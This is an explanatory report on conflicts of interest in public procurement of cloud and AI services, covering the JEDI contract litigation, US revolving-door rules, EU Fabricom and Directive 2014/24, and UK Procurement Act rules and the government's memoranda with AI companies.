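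Anthony DeMartino consulted for AWS before he became chief of staff to the deputy secretary of defense. In April 2017, an ethics lawyer warned him to check before working on anything that involved Amazon. He later arranged JEDI meetings, passed on the deputy secretary's questions and helped edit an opinion article about the project. The contracting officer wrote that DeMartino had worked with the ethics office throughout his time at the department. According to Bruggink, DeMartino sought its advice on JEDI only in 2018, after people began asking about his past.

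The third official, Victor Gavin, was a deputy assistant secretary of the Navy. Between August 2017 and January 2018 he discussed his retirement plans with an AWS recruiter. In October 2017 he attended a JEDI planning meeting to describe the Navy's experience with cloud services. He went to another meeting in April 2018, a week after AWS had offered him a job, but there he argued for using several suppliers, the opposite of what AWS had recommended.

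### What the contracting officer found

In July 2018 the contracting officer concluded that none of this had affected the purchase, partly because Ubhi had withdrawn promptly. In February 2019, during Oracle's lawsuit, AWS wrote to the department that some of Ubhi's statements were false. The department had not discovered this itself in the 15 months since he left.

The officer reopened her review. She interviewed colleagues and ethics lawyers, read the team's messages and compared Ubhi's pay package with typical AWS offers to see whether it looked like payment for secrets. She found that he had violated the FAR's ban on conflicts of interest. She also referred him to the department's inspector general for possibly violating the criminal statute that bars officials from working on matters affecting a company they are negotiating with for a job. She later found that Gavin had also violated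 the FAR.

She still concluded that the misconduct had not affected the competition. More than 70 people had worked substantially on JEDI before bids arrived. Ubhi had worked with others on an early description of the problem and made about 100 changes to it, many of them minor. He had made eight edits to the request for information, all in two sentences. AWS had placed him in a team for startups, away from its JEDI bid, and its employees swore that he had told them nothing useful.

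### Why the courts upheld the procurement

Oracle lost in the Court of Federal Claims in 2019 and on appeal the next year. One reason, unrelated to the officials, was that Oracle admittedly did not meet a first-stage requirement when bids were due. Bidders needed three data centers at least 150 miles apart, offering services with a particular federal security authorization. Both courts agreed with Oracle that the department had used the wrong legal exception to justify a single award. But they held that the mistake had not harmed Oracle, because the department would have set the same security requirements if it had chosen several suppliers.

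Oracle could overcome this only by showing that the conflicts had shaped the security requirement itself or tainted the whole contract. Citing a 1961 Supreme Court decision, it argued that a criminal conflict of interest automatically invalidates a contract. Bryson (2020), in *Oracle America, Inc. v. United States*, rejected that reading and required a causal link between the misconduct and the contract's terms. The court also had to accept the contracting officer's findings as long as they were rational. Bryson called some of the conduct troubling but agreed that it had not affected the procurement.

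The evidence on the security requirement supports this conclusion fairly well. Ubhi had no serious technical role, and the department first published its screening criteria in March 2018, more than three months after he left. The evidence on the single award is weaker. Bryson reasoned that decision-makers had expressed a preference for one supplier before Ubhi got involved, citing a steering group meeting in September 2017. But the contracting officer dated Ubhi's involvement from September 13, and Bruggink lists him among those at the group's meeting the next day. A better argument is that officials were still debating the question in April 2018. Even so, Ubhi could have influenced that debate if he helped set its starting position before he left.

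The finding that Ubhi gave AWS nothing useful relied heavily on statements from AWS staff and from Ubhi, who had deceived both employers. But in April 2020 the inspector general reached the same conclusion after a separate review. He found that Ubhi had made three false statements but that the department had largely discarded Ubhi's work. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

There are good reasons to require a causal link. If any serious conflict voided a contract, one dishonest employee could undo years of work by dozens of honest ones, and losing bidders would have a strong incentive to look for one. But under the rule, a competitor must prove what happened inside an agency and another company, while the agency's own account gets the benefit of the doubt. The rule seems too lenient when the conflicted official wrote the criteria or scored the bids. In the 2006 HHS case, conflicted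 panelists reviewed the proposal themselves, and GAO did not require proof of actual bias.

Oracle's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2021) asked the Supreme Court whether judges should defer to an agency on this question when an official has broken the criminal conflict law. In October 2021, the court declined to hear the case.

The Defense Department chose Microsoft for the JEDI contract in October 2019. Amazon sued, alleging that President Trump had turned the department against it, and a judge halted the work in February 2020. The department canceled JEDI in July 2021, saying the contract no longer met its needs. In December 2022 it divided a replacement worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

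### Officials who leave for a supplier

The Procurement Integrity Act, which contains the federal bans on disclosing bids, also restricts where some officials can work after a purchase. A former official who had a key role in a contract worth more than $10 million cannot accept pay from the contractor for one year. Key roles include contracting officer, program manager and member of the board that evaluates the bids. The ban also covers officials who personally decided to award the contract.

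It would not have stopped Ubhi from joining AWS. He worked on market research and early drafts, left almost two years before the award, and joined a company that lost the bid. His main offense was to keep working on JEDI while he negotiated for the job, and the rules against that depended on him to report the negotiations.

The ban can also miss senior officials. FedScoop's *The revolving door for tech officials at Trump's DHS* describes Chris Granger, who was deputy chief information officer at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In September 2025, his office chose a subsidiary of the contractor CACI for desktop support worth up to $983 million. He joined CACI less than two months later. CACI says that he had no part in the decision and works in a different line of business. If that is true, the ban did not apply to him, even though he was the office's second in command.

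A former official can also work for a part of the contractor that sells different products. In principle, this lets former officials use their expertise without exploiting what they know about a particular contract. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told FedScoop he suspects that colleagues working on the contract still ask them for help.

The compensation ban does not address officials who come from a supplier. Antoine McCord came to DHS from Anduril, a defense technology company, and became its chief information officer in March 2025. He kept some Anduril stock. Six months after he left the company, DHS awarded it $363 million for border surveillance towers and sensors. He has since returned to Anduril. DHS says that he disclosed his interests, took ethics advice and had no authority to sign contracts. But the law gives the chief information officer a role in technology contracts, so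 his lack of signing authority does not settle whether he influenced them. Ethics experts who spoke to FedScoop did not call any of these moves illegal.

A longer ban would close some of these gaps, but it would also make government jobs less attractive to the engineers agencies need to question AI developers properly. For an official in Ubhi's position, agencies would probably do better to ask everyone on a project about job talks at regular intervals, starting with market research. This would make a false answer easier to prove, though it wouldn't stop a determined liar from giving one.

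### Conflicts across the layers of AI supply

Amazon's interest in JEDI was obvious because it was bidding, but in AI a company may profit from a contract awarded to another company. In the interview with GovCon Intelligence about her article *Buying Blind* (2026), Tillipman compares the AI supply chain to a wedding cake, with chips, data and cloud services at the base, then general-purpose models, then applications, and human oversight at the top. She warns that conflicts can arise throughout these layers, including from usage data and logs.

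The table gives examples of how this could happen when an agency buys a language model.

| Layer | Possible conflict | Why the agency might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A chip maker advises the agency on hardware while owning part of a model developer | The stake may be too small to make the two companies affiliates |
| Cloud | A cloud company hosts a rival's model for the agency, learns how staff use it, then bids with its own | The data comes from running the service, so nobody decided to hand it over |
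| Models | A developer customizes one model for the agency and advises it on what to buy next | The advice looks like ordinary technical support |
| Applications | A software firm compares models for the agency while its own products depend on one of them | The dependence appears only in a private contract |

The cloud example is probably the hardest to police. A company that runs a service needs some usage data to bill the customer and fix faults, and part of what it learns is just a natural advantage of experience. But records of the questions caseworkers ask and the answers they reject would help a developer improve a competing product. An agency can reduce the problem by stating in the contract which data the supplier may keep and who may see it.

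Tillipman argues more broadly that risky buying leads to risky deployment when agencies lack the training and infrastructure to manage AI. She also notes that the FAR overhaul has coincided with staff buyouts and retirements. This makes conflicts harder to catch, since a contracting officer who does not know which model an application uses has little reason to ask about its developer. As a simple first step, agencies could ask every bidder and adviser to name the companies whose chips, cloud services and models it relies on, and to say which of them own part of it.

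### A developer that helps to write the benchmark

Suppose the HHS office with the billing questions pays a developer $400,000 to help write a benchmark. The developer helps choose 1,000 questions from clinics, drafts the correct answers and suggests how to score partly correct ones. A year later, the developer bids to supply the office with a model, and the office bases most of the technical score for bids on the benchmark.

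A developer that helped a government write a test its own model will take has an organizational conflict of interest, even if it acted honestly. Its engineers may have chosen questions the model handles well, or given more credit for the long, cautious answers it tends to produce. They have also seen the test. No single remedy addresses all of these problems.

It would have been best for the office to avoid the conflict by writing the benchmark itself or hiring a university group that sells no models. But its own staff may not know how to test a language model, and outside experts may have research funding from a developer. The office could ask several developers to contribute questions, which would reduce each one's influence, but they might still share habits that disadvantage a smaller competitor. Once the developer has finished the benchmark, the office can no longer avoid the conflict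 this way.

A limit on future contracts would let the developer help as long as it agreed not to bid on purchases scored with the benchmark. The proposed rule would require a limit here, because the work calls for judgment and could create an unfair advantage. The main drawback is that leading developers may refuse the job, since the later contract is worth far more. The limit also might not cover a cloud company that sells the developer's model but is not its affiliate. If the limit expires while the office still uses the same questions, the risk of an unfair advantage returns.

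A firewall is a poor fit because, although it could stop the people who wrote the benchmark from talking to the bid team, the developer's influence would remain in the questions and scoring. Under the proposed rule, a firewall could clear an affiliate for a later contract, but not the original contractor. Keeping employees apart also won't remove what the model has learned from the questions if they have entered the developer's training data.

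The office could instead equalize access by giving every bidder the whole benchmark. But bidders could then train their models on the questions, and a high score might show little more than memorization. Publishing the scoring method and some sample questions would be safer. The office would still need somebody else to write new questions for the real test, and would have to check whether the scoring favored one style of answer.

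Excluding the developer keeps its inside knowledge out of the competition. Under the proposed rule, exclusion may be the only adequate response when a company has helped develop the solicitation. But it could deprive the office of the best model in a market with few suppliers, and EU law makes exclusion after preparatory work a last resort. Exclusion also doesn't fix the benchmark, which could still favor a similar model from another company.

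A waiver would let the purchase proceed but would leave both advantages in place. A waiver might be reasonable in an emergency if only this developer could do the work. In an ordinary competition, rivals would have good reason not to bid.

If the office bought the model as a commercial product, the purchase would be exempt from the proposed conflict rules, although Part 10 would still forbid giving the developer an unfair advantage during market research. A limit written into the earlier $400,000 contract should still bind the developer. The office would therefore do best to decide whether it wants a company as an adviser or as a bidder before hiring it to write the benchmark.

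## EU market consultations and the Fabricom judgment

In *Fabricom SA v Belgian State* (2005), the European Court of Justice ruled against a Belgian rule that automatically barred companies from bidding for contracts they had helped to prepare. The judgment still shapes how public bodies in the EU treat such companies. For example, a European agency could not automatically exclude an AI developer from bidding because it had helped to write the agency's benchmark.

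### The Belgian rule

The Belgian rule barred a company from bidding for a public contract if it had carried out research, experiments, studies or development for that contract. Fabricom, a contractor that often bid for work in sectors such as water and energy, challenged the rule. Belgium's highest administrative court referred two cases, C-21/03 and C-34/03, to the Court of Justice.

The rule had a serious argument behind it. A company that does preparatory work learns things about the contract that help it write a better bid. It may also steer the contract's terms in its own favor, perhaps without meaning to. US law treats these as separate conflicts of interest, unequal access to information and biased ground rules, but one preparatory study can easily produce both.

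The court accepted that such a company may have an advantage, so equal treatment does not require a buyer to treat it like every other bidder. But it held that the Belgian rule went further than equal treatment required, because the company had no chance to prove that its experience could not distort competition in the particular case. For example, if a developer spends two weeks checking whether a ministry's servers could run a language model, and the ministry publishes the whole report, other bidders can read the findings, so excluding the developer would reduce competition without protecting them.

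Belgium treated affiliates of the company less harshly. Before excluding an affiliate, the buyer had to write to it and give it at least 12 days to provide evidence, for example of its independence from the company. But the buyer could delay its decision until it had finished examining the bids. The court also ruled against this, because an affiliate might learn of its exclusion too late for anyone to usefully correct a mistake. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Fabricom SA Procurement Decision Issued* concludes that a buyer should not wait until the company has lost any effective remedy.

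The judgment leaves officials with a harder job than the Belgian rule did. They could apply the ban without working out what a company had learned. After *Fabricom*, they must assess that case by case, usually knowing less about it than the company does. The company may also have to prove that what it learned gave it no unfair advantage. Under US case law, by contrast, the contracting officer needs hard facts to exclude a bidder.

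The argument against a ban is stronger for AI than it was for Belgian construction work, because AI has few suppliers and a ban would make a ministry choose between learning from a developer and buying from it.

### What the 2014 directive requires

Nine years later, the EU wrote the court's approach into *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014), which covers most public purchases above certain values. Each member state applies the directive through its own national law.

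Article 40 lets buyers consult the market before starting a procurement. They can tell suppliers about their plans and take advice from independent experts, other authorities or the suppliers themselves. They may use this advice as long as it does not distort competition or lead to discrimination or a lack of transparency. The older rules that the European Court of Justice quoted in *Fabricom* also allowed advice, provided it did not preclude competition. The new condition is stricter, because advice can distort competition without precluding it. Unlike Part 10 of the US regulation, Article 40 does not require market research.

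Article 41, in the part of the directive called *Rules on Public Contracts*, sets out what happens when an adviser wants to bid. It covers any bidder that advised the buyer or was "otherwise" involved in preparing the procurement, and any company related to that bidder. The buyer then has to do the following:

1. Give the other bidders the relevant information that the company and the buyer exchanged, or that resulted from the company's involvement.
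2. Set a deadline that gives the others adequate time to use it.
3. Exclude the company only if there is no other way to ensure equal treatment, and first let it try to prove that its involvement can't distort competition.
4. Record these measures in the written report on the procurement.

Article 41 applies even without a contract or payment, unlike the US proposal of January 2025, so it also covers advice that a developer gives in an unpaid meeting. However, it may not cover a cloud company that resells the developer's model, a gap it shares with a US limit on future contracts.

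Article 24 requires member states to ensure that buyers prevent, identify and remedy conflicts of interest among the people who run a purchase, whether they are the buyer's own staff or work for an outside firm. It covers direct and indirect financial, economic or other personal interests that someone might perceive as compromising a person's impartiality, so the appearance of bias is enough to require action. Deap Ubhi's job talks with Amazon during the JEDI planning would clearly count. But like the American rules, Article 24 works only if the buyer learns of the conflict.

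Under Article 21, officials may not disclose information that a supplier has designated as confidential, including trade secrets, unless the directive or national law provides otherwise. They can also require suppliers to protect confidential information that the buyer gives them. The limit on disclosure can conflict with Article 41, because a developer could mark everything it hands over as confidential and leave officials little to share with its rivals. A ministry can reduce the problem by agreeing with the developer before the first meeting on what it may pass on.

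### Moving the discussion into the competition

Market consultations take place before the competition starts, and the directive sets few rules for running them. The European Union also offers buyers two procedures that allow detailed discussion during the competition.

In a competitive dialogue, the buyer describes its needs and asks companies to apply. The buyer can use this procedure when, for example, existing products would need adapting or officials can't write a precise technical specification. It normally invites at least three suitable companies and discusses all aspects of the contract with each. It can drop solutions in successive rounds, and once it has found one or more that would meet its needs, it closes the dialogue and asks the remaining companies for final bids. It then chooses the bid with the best ratio of quality to price.

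This could suit a ministry that wants to answer letters faster but doesn't know whether it needs a chatbot, a search tool or both. One developer might propose a model that drafts each reply from scratch, and another a model that picks paragraphs from approved letters. The ministry can't tell one developer about the other's solution without that other developer's agreement. The agreement has to refer to the specific information the ministry wants to pass on, so a general waiver at the start is not enough.

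The rule also limits the ministry's ability to combine the best parts of both proposals, which is a real drawback, but without it developers would probably hold back their best ideas until the final bid. Some leaks are hard to prevent. An official who has just heard about the approved paragraphs may ask the other developer how it would stop the model from inventing legal advice, and the question itself is a hint. The ministry can reduce this risk by writing a common list of questions before the first meeting.

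In an innovation partnership, the buyer pays one or more partners to develop something it can't get on the market. The buyer can then purchase the result without a new competition if it meets the agreed performance and cost. The work proceeds in phases with intermediate targets, and the buyer can end the partnership or drop a partner after each phase. If there are several partners, each does its research separately, and the buyer may not reveal one partner's solution to the others without that partner's agreement. The procurement documents must set out who will own the intellectual property.

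A speech system for a minority language that no existing model handles well might qualify for an innovation partnership, but an ordinary writing assistant would not, because many companies sell one. AI products change quickly, so a ministry could start a three-year partnership and find after one year that a general model does the same job. This makes the right to stop after each phase particularly valuable for AI projects.

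### A free pilot at a ministry

Suppose a labor ministry lets a developer run its model for free for six months, and two hundred officials use it to draft replies to questions about unemployment benefits. The ministry then decides to buy such a tool through an open tender, and the developer wants to bid.

The developer might say that Article 41 doesn't apply, because nobody had planned a purchase when the pilot began. The ministry would be unwise to rely on this. If its officials used the pilot to decide what to ask for, the developer was probably involved in preparing the procurement, whatever anyone intended at the start. The ministry would therefore have to give the other bidders the relevant information, which would probably include:

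- the dates of the pilot, the number of users, the tasks they gave the model and any terms about a later purchase;
- the questions, manuals and past replies that the ministry gave to the developer, without personal details;
- the facts about the ministry's computer systems and security rules that the developer needed to connect its model;
- the ministry's own findings, such as how often officials corrected a draft and which questions caused the most mistakes;
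- the developer's advice on the requirements, and anything officials told it about the budget, timetable or scoring.

The ministry should not hand over the developer's code, confidential prices or instructions for the model. It can probably share the error rates, because Article 21 protects information that a supplier forwards to the buyer, and the ministry measured the errors itself. The developer may still consider them confidential, since they show competitors where its product is weak. A pilot agreement that made all results secret could also prevent the ministry from sharing them. The ministry should refuse such a clause, because it might later be unable to treat bidders equally and have to exclude the developer.

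If the developer worked with real letters from unemployed people, the ministry may have no legal basis for sending this personal data to five more companies. It could instead remove names and other identifying details from the letters, write realistic substitutes, or let bidders test their models on a secure ministry computer.

Rivals also need time to prepare their bids. The directive's usual minimum for an open tender is 35 days, or 30 if bids are submitted electronically. This may be enough for a company that only has to read a report, but a developer that needs to test its model on thousands of benefit questions will want longer. The ministry does not have to give everyone six months, because much of the pilot was spent solving problems that its published findings will describe.

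Even if the ministry shares all of this, the first developer will keep some advantages. Its engineers have seen which manuals contradict each other and which questions officials word badly, and they have spent months adjusting the model to cope. If the developer fine-tuned the model on the ministry's letters, the benefit remains in the weights. The developer may also have already built the connections to the ministry's systems, so it can offer a lower price.

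The pilot also affects the officials, in ways that publishing its results does not correct. They are used to the developer's product and may score it higher for that reason alone. Because it is the only product they have tried, they may also think of its features as requirements.

The ministry could run blind tests in which officials score drafts without knowing which model wrote them. It could use new questions that no bidder has seen, and ask somebody outside the pilot to check whether each requirement is necessary. It could also count the cost of connecting a new model separately from the price of the service. The engineers would still have their experience, but that is close to what the US proposal calls a natural advantage, and the law probably should not try to remove it. The ministry's mistake was to let only one company learn. Running pilots with two or three developers would have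 been fairer, though more work for its staff.

Exclusion would make sense if, for example, the developer had written requirements that only its own model could meet and the ministry had no time to rewrite them. Before excluding the developer, the ministry would have to give it a chance to respond. The developer could show which files it received, that the other bidders now have them, and that it did not train on the letters. Under *Fabricom*, the ministry could not put off the question until after it had examined the bids. Britain has its own exclusion rule for suppliers that gain an unfair advantage from early talks.

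### Model clauses for AI contracts

A ministry that plans to buy AI can also use early talks to find out which contract terms developers will accept. It can start from the EU's model clauses for AI contracts, which a Commission-supported community of public buyers published in September 2023 and updated on March 5, 2025, to match the final text of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* lists a full version for high-risk AI, a light version that buyers can adapt for other systems, and a commentary. A system that decides who is eligible for unemployment benefits would generally need the full version, while a tool that only drafts letters could probably use the light one.

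Even the light version of the model clauses covers much of what a buyer would want to know. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems* lists technical documentation, user instructions, logs and record-keeping, along with duties on risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity.

The clauses bind nobody unless a buyer puts them in a contract. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a disclaimer that it is a working document and not the Commission's official position, and that those who use it bear full responsibility. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, calls the 2025 update really minor in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* and complains that the commentary does little to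 explain how to fit the clauses into the rest of a contract.

This is a fair criticism, because a small city without an AI lawyer needs that explanation most. The clauses are still useful before a tender. The labor ministry could send them to every developer it consults and ask which ones they would refuse, and why. If every developer objects to the same clause, it may be unrealistic, but if only one does, the ministry has learned something about that developer. The ministry could also put the clauses on documentation and logs into the pilot agreement, which would make it much easier to show rivals what happened.

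### The Commission's reform

On September 9, 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the 2014 directive and two related ones with a single regulation, the Public Procurement Act. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so national governments would have less room to vary the rules. The Commission had published a critical evaluation of the directives in October 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to a draft that leaked in the summer says the evaluation found that the directives' complexity creates legal uncertainty for buyers and suppliers. It also notes that EU auditors had found less competition for public contracts and more tenders with a single bidder.

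The proposal would encourage buyers to consult the market as a standard part of their preparation. According to the leaked memorandum, it would also include safeguards against distorted competition. Encouragement may help officials who avoid suppliers out of caution, which was also the aim of the 2022 US rule. But it does not help them decide how much a pilot has distorted competition for a tender, so the details of the safeguards will matter more.

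The number of procedures would fall from five to three. Mondaq's *New EU Public Procurement Regulation Replaces 2014 Directives* (2026) describes them as follows:

- The open procedure, which any interested company can enter and which may include negotiation.
- The dynamic procedure, for repeat purchases from a pool of companies that have already joined.
- The innovation procedure, in which the buyer presents a problem instead of a specification, then consults the market, selects participants, and tests and assesses their solutions before it buys.

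The draft regulation would end competitive dialogue as a separate procedure, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation*, but buyers could still negotiate in the open procedure. The innovation procedure might suit AI better than the current options, because the labor ministry's pilot would become part of the competition and several developers could take part on equal terms. But testing several models on a ministry's own data takes money and skilled staff, and a buyer short of both may still prefer a free offer from one developer.

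Another change would help newcomers by preventing buyers from demanding previous public-sector experience unless the contract's complexity justified it. A ministry could then not easily require bidders to have run a pilot like its own. The proposal would also make quality count for at least 30% of the score in most cases, unless the buyer justified a different approach. This would give AI developers more reason to influence how officials measure quality. The provision may still change. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026) reports that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, criticized it in April 2026 and gave a positive opinion in June only "with reservations".

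The Commission invited comments until November 11, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Public Procurement Act* (2026) reports that Germany's states passed resolutions in October that welcomed simpler rules but objected to a regulation that applies directly. The Commission, the European Parliament and the member states' governments aim to finish negotiating by the end of 2027. Until a new law applies, public buyers will still follow the 2014 directive, including Article 41.

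## The UK's market engagement rules and its memoranda with AI companies

Britain's rules on early talks resemble the EU's, with the major addition that a buyer that consults suppliers before a tender must publish a notice about it or explain why it didn't. The *Procurement Act 2023* (2023) covers the talks in section 16 and the notice in section 17.

### What officials may discuss

Suppose a city council wants an AI system to answer tenants' calls about repairs. Before it publishes a tender notice, section 16 lets it talk to suppliers and other people for six purposes:

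1. To develop its requirements and its approach to the purchase.
2. To design the procedure, the conditions for taking part or the award criteria.
3. To prepare the tender notice and documents.
4. To identify companies that may be able to do the work.
5. To identify likely contract terms.
6. To build suppliers' capacity for the contract.

The Procurement Act 2023 calls talks before a procurement begins preliminary market engagement, and its list of permitted purposes covers nearly everything a buyer would want to discuss. A council buying an AI system to handle phone calls, for example, could ask developers what share of calls the system should pass to a human, how they view its plan for scoring bids, and who would accept liability if the system missed a gas leak. According to the UK government's *Guidance on Preliminary Market Engagement* (2024), a conversation counts as engagement because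 of its purpose, whether or not officials consider it formal, so it would include a council engineer asking a developer over coffee how to test bidders' systems on regional accents.

The council must take steps to ensure that the talks give no participant an unfair advantage and do not otherwise distort competition. The Act gives no examples, but the guidance suggests sharing the relevant information and giving bidders enough time, the two steps that the older regulations named.

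If one developer listened to 3,000 recorded repair calls at a workshop in January, the council can offer the recordings to every bidder and set a later deadline. But if the council deleted the recordings in the spring, it may have no way to undo the developer's advantage. A buyer must exclude a supplier whose advantage it considers unfair and unavoidable. The exclusion also covers direct awards, so the council could not normally drop the competition and give the developer the contract.

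Like Section 16, EU law treats exclusion as a last resort, but it follows *Fabricom* in first giving the company a chance to defend itself. Section 16 doesn't require this, though a prudent council would do it anyway. A bigger weakness is that the council judges its own conduct, because to exclude the developer it would have to admit that it had run the workshop badly.

### The notice and the record

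Section 17 helps competitors find out about the talks. A buyer that has held talks must either publish a preliminary market engagement notice before the tender notice or explain in the tender notice why it did not. The council could use the preliminary notice to invite developers to the January workshop. It could also publish one afterward to report the results.

A developer can learn the facts of a workshop from a later report, but an invitation is much more useful because it lets the developer argue against a requirement while officials are still undecided. Under the guidance, most buyers are expected to publish an invitation and give suppliers time to prepare, but the law sets no minimum period. The guidance gives national security and the risk that a critical service will fail as examples of good reasons to publish nothing. Anyone who doubts a buyer's reasons can raise concerns with the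 buyer or with the government's Procurement Review Unit.

HHS staff must justify in writing a decision not to engage suppliers on a risky or complex purchase. The British rule creates the opposite incentive, because a council doesn't have to explain a decision not to talk to suppliers, so officials can avoid paperwork by skipping the conversation.

The guidance also advises buyers to keep a record of what they told suppliers and what suppliers told them, and ideally to include it in the tender documents. Buyers should decide how to handle confidential material before the first meeting. They may limit the number of participants or hold sessions only for small firms, as long as this doesn't create an unfair advantage. They should not use the talks to tailor a purchase to one supplier.

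### The conflicts assessment

Before a buyer publishes a tender notice, or a transparency notice announcing a direct award, it must prepare a written conflicts assessment. According to the UK government's *Guidance on Conflicts of Interest* (2024), the assessment records actual and potential conflicts and what the buyer is doing about them. It covers everyone who could influence a decision on the purchase, including consultants, special advisers and ministers. These rules apply to defense contracts, which the earlier conflict provisions did not cover.

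If a reasonable person might wrongly see a conflict of interest, the assessment must also record how the council will show that none exists. For example, the council's housing director might have a brother who works for one of the developers, in a department that has nothing to do with the bid.

The buyer has to keep its conflicts assessment up to date and confirm in its main notices that it has done so. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, so the public sees only the word "yes" next to a heading about conflicts.

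### Five memoranda

In 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led on AI policy at the time, signed memoranda of understanding with five companies. The first was the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February. The two sides planned to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. Anthropic would also continue its research with UK AISI and contribute data on how people use its models.

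OpenAI's memorandum followed in July and is broader. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers the use of AI throughout government and names justice, defense and education technology as possible areas. OpenAI might also invest in computing infrastructure and set up a new program for sharing technical information with UK AISI. The memorandum uses the word "may" for most of these items.

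Two companies signed memoranda with the UK government in June. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025) concerns AI in telecommunications networks. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) provides for possible pilots with the government's digital teams. It also covers defense, where the work might include "informing the development of policy positions". Such work could let Cohere shape the rules for its later sales in its favor.

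The fullest memorandum is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025), which lasts 36 months. Under it, Google would explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, might lend engineers to government departments, and would try to build a version of its Gemini model based on England's school curriculum. Google would also give British scientists priority access to its scientific tools and UK AISI priority access to its most advanced models.

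The government's commitments in these agreements are vaguer. It mainly offers contact with departments and a role in working out where AI could help them. Both are valuable to a company that hopes to sell to those departments.

The memoranda with the four model developers are voluntary and not legally binding. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts cover later purchases in one awkward sentence, that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", which presumably means the government remains free to buy from anyone. The Google text is clearer. It creates no financial commitments, and taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google in any competition. Under it, neither side intends to do anything that could create an organizational conflict of interest.

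The Google wording is an improvement, but Google's engineers could still gain an advantage while working inside a department, as the developer did in the labor ministry's pilot. None of the four texts describes how a department would share the useful facts with other bidders.

### Do the talks count as market engagement?

Section 16 covers talks that take place before a tender notice, relate to a public contract and serve one of the six purposes. It probably doesn't cover a general memorandum if nobody has a particular contract in mind, but it may cover the work that follows.

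DSIT later selected Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic described the project as building on the memorandum, and its subject is very close to what the parties had agreed to explore in the memorandum. If officials used the earlier talks to decide what such an assistant should do, they were developing requirements, the first purpose on the list. But section 16 would apply only if DSIT had been planning to publish a tender notice. Under the guidance, the definition excludes talks before a direct award or before an order under a framework, a standing agreement with approved suppliers.

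| Conversation | Is it preliminary market engagement? | What the buyer must do |
|---|---|---|
| A developer briefs DSIT on what its next models may be able to do | Probably not, if no contract is in view | Nothing under sections 16 and 17 |
| A developer helps a department decide what to ask for in a coming tender | Yes | Prevent unfair advantage; publish a notice or explain why not |
| A department runs a free pilot and decides to hold a tender six months later | Unclear at first; yes once the pilot informs the tender | Share what the developer learned, and report the pilot in a notice |
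| A department works out terms with the only company it plans to use | No | Justify the direct award, assess conflicts and publish a transparency notice |

When talks fall outside section 16, the buyer has no duty to publish an engagement notice, and that section's exclusion rule doesn't apply. The purchase itself is still subject to the conflict-of-interest rules and the Act's general objectives, which include sharing information and acting with integrity. Oddly, a department that has already settled on one developer can talk to it for months without telling the market, although it would have to do so if it consulted ten developers before a competition.

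The guidance lets buyers publish an engagement notice voluntarily in these cases. DSIT could publish one for each memorandum whenever a discussion turns to a specific service, listing the pilots, the data it has shared and the problems it has described. This would take little effort and give other companies something to respond to.

### What the memoranda have produced

The argument for the memoranda is that they let officials learn early what new models can do and give government testers access to those models, without committing taxpayers to buy anything.

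The strongest evidence concerns testing. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, told Parliament in March 2026 that work with UK AISI had helped OpenAI and Anthropic fix dozens of vulnerabilities before releasing their models. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, includes his answer in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI was also the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos for safety testing.

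The memoranda may not have achieved much of this. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts both refer to partnerships that the companies already had with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Google DeepMind had worked with AISI for two years, and AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research memorandum between them. The testing might well have continued without any broader deal.

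There is less evidence of early learning. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months*, reported that DSIT had run no trials under its memorandum with OpenAI in that time. DSIT disclosed this in response to a freedom of information request from Valliance, a consultancy that advises companies on AI and gains publicity from such findings. Narayan's answer said that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice to support businesses. The two accounts could both be accurate, because the request went to a different department and a collaboration need not include a trial. Many commitments in the Google memorandum were also still in their early phases in February 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2026).

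Narayan was asked whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with the three companies. He referred to the published texts, which contain no targets or delivery dates, and gave examples of work under way.

The promise not to commit public money has held up better. OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can sign a memorandum without making a sale. Anthropic's suggests that signing can still lead to valuable knowledge, because the company that builds the first GOV.UK assistant will know more than anyone else about how to build another.

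Critics object that the memoranda favor the largest companies. A member of Parliament asked how many of the memoranda were with companies headquartered in the UK. In Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), Narayan named all five companies and said each had its headquarters or a significant office in the country, but he didn't say how many were headquartered there. He also pointed to a new commercial strategy meant to help British startups sell to the government. In June 2026, the government signed a joint statement on close collaboration with Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to DSIT's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*.

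The UK has good reason to sign testing agreements with a few large developers, because they make the models that UK AISI most needs to examine. That reason doesn't apply to a curriculum chatbot or an assistant for job seekers, which smaller firms could also build, sometimes on top of another company's model. Because the memoranda put both kinds of work in one document, a company's help with safety testing could earn it goodwill that helps it sell to the government, even if no official intends this.

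The other main objection is secrecy. Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal* reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, called the OpenAI memorandum "very thin on detail". DSIT published the texts, which developers and evaluators usually don't do with their agreements. But the texts describe intentions, and it took a freedom of information request to find out what had happened under one of them.

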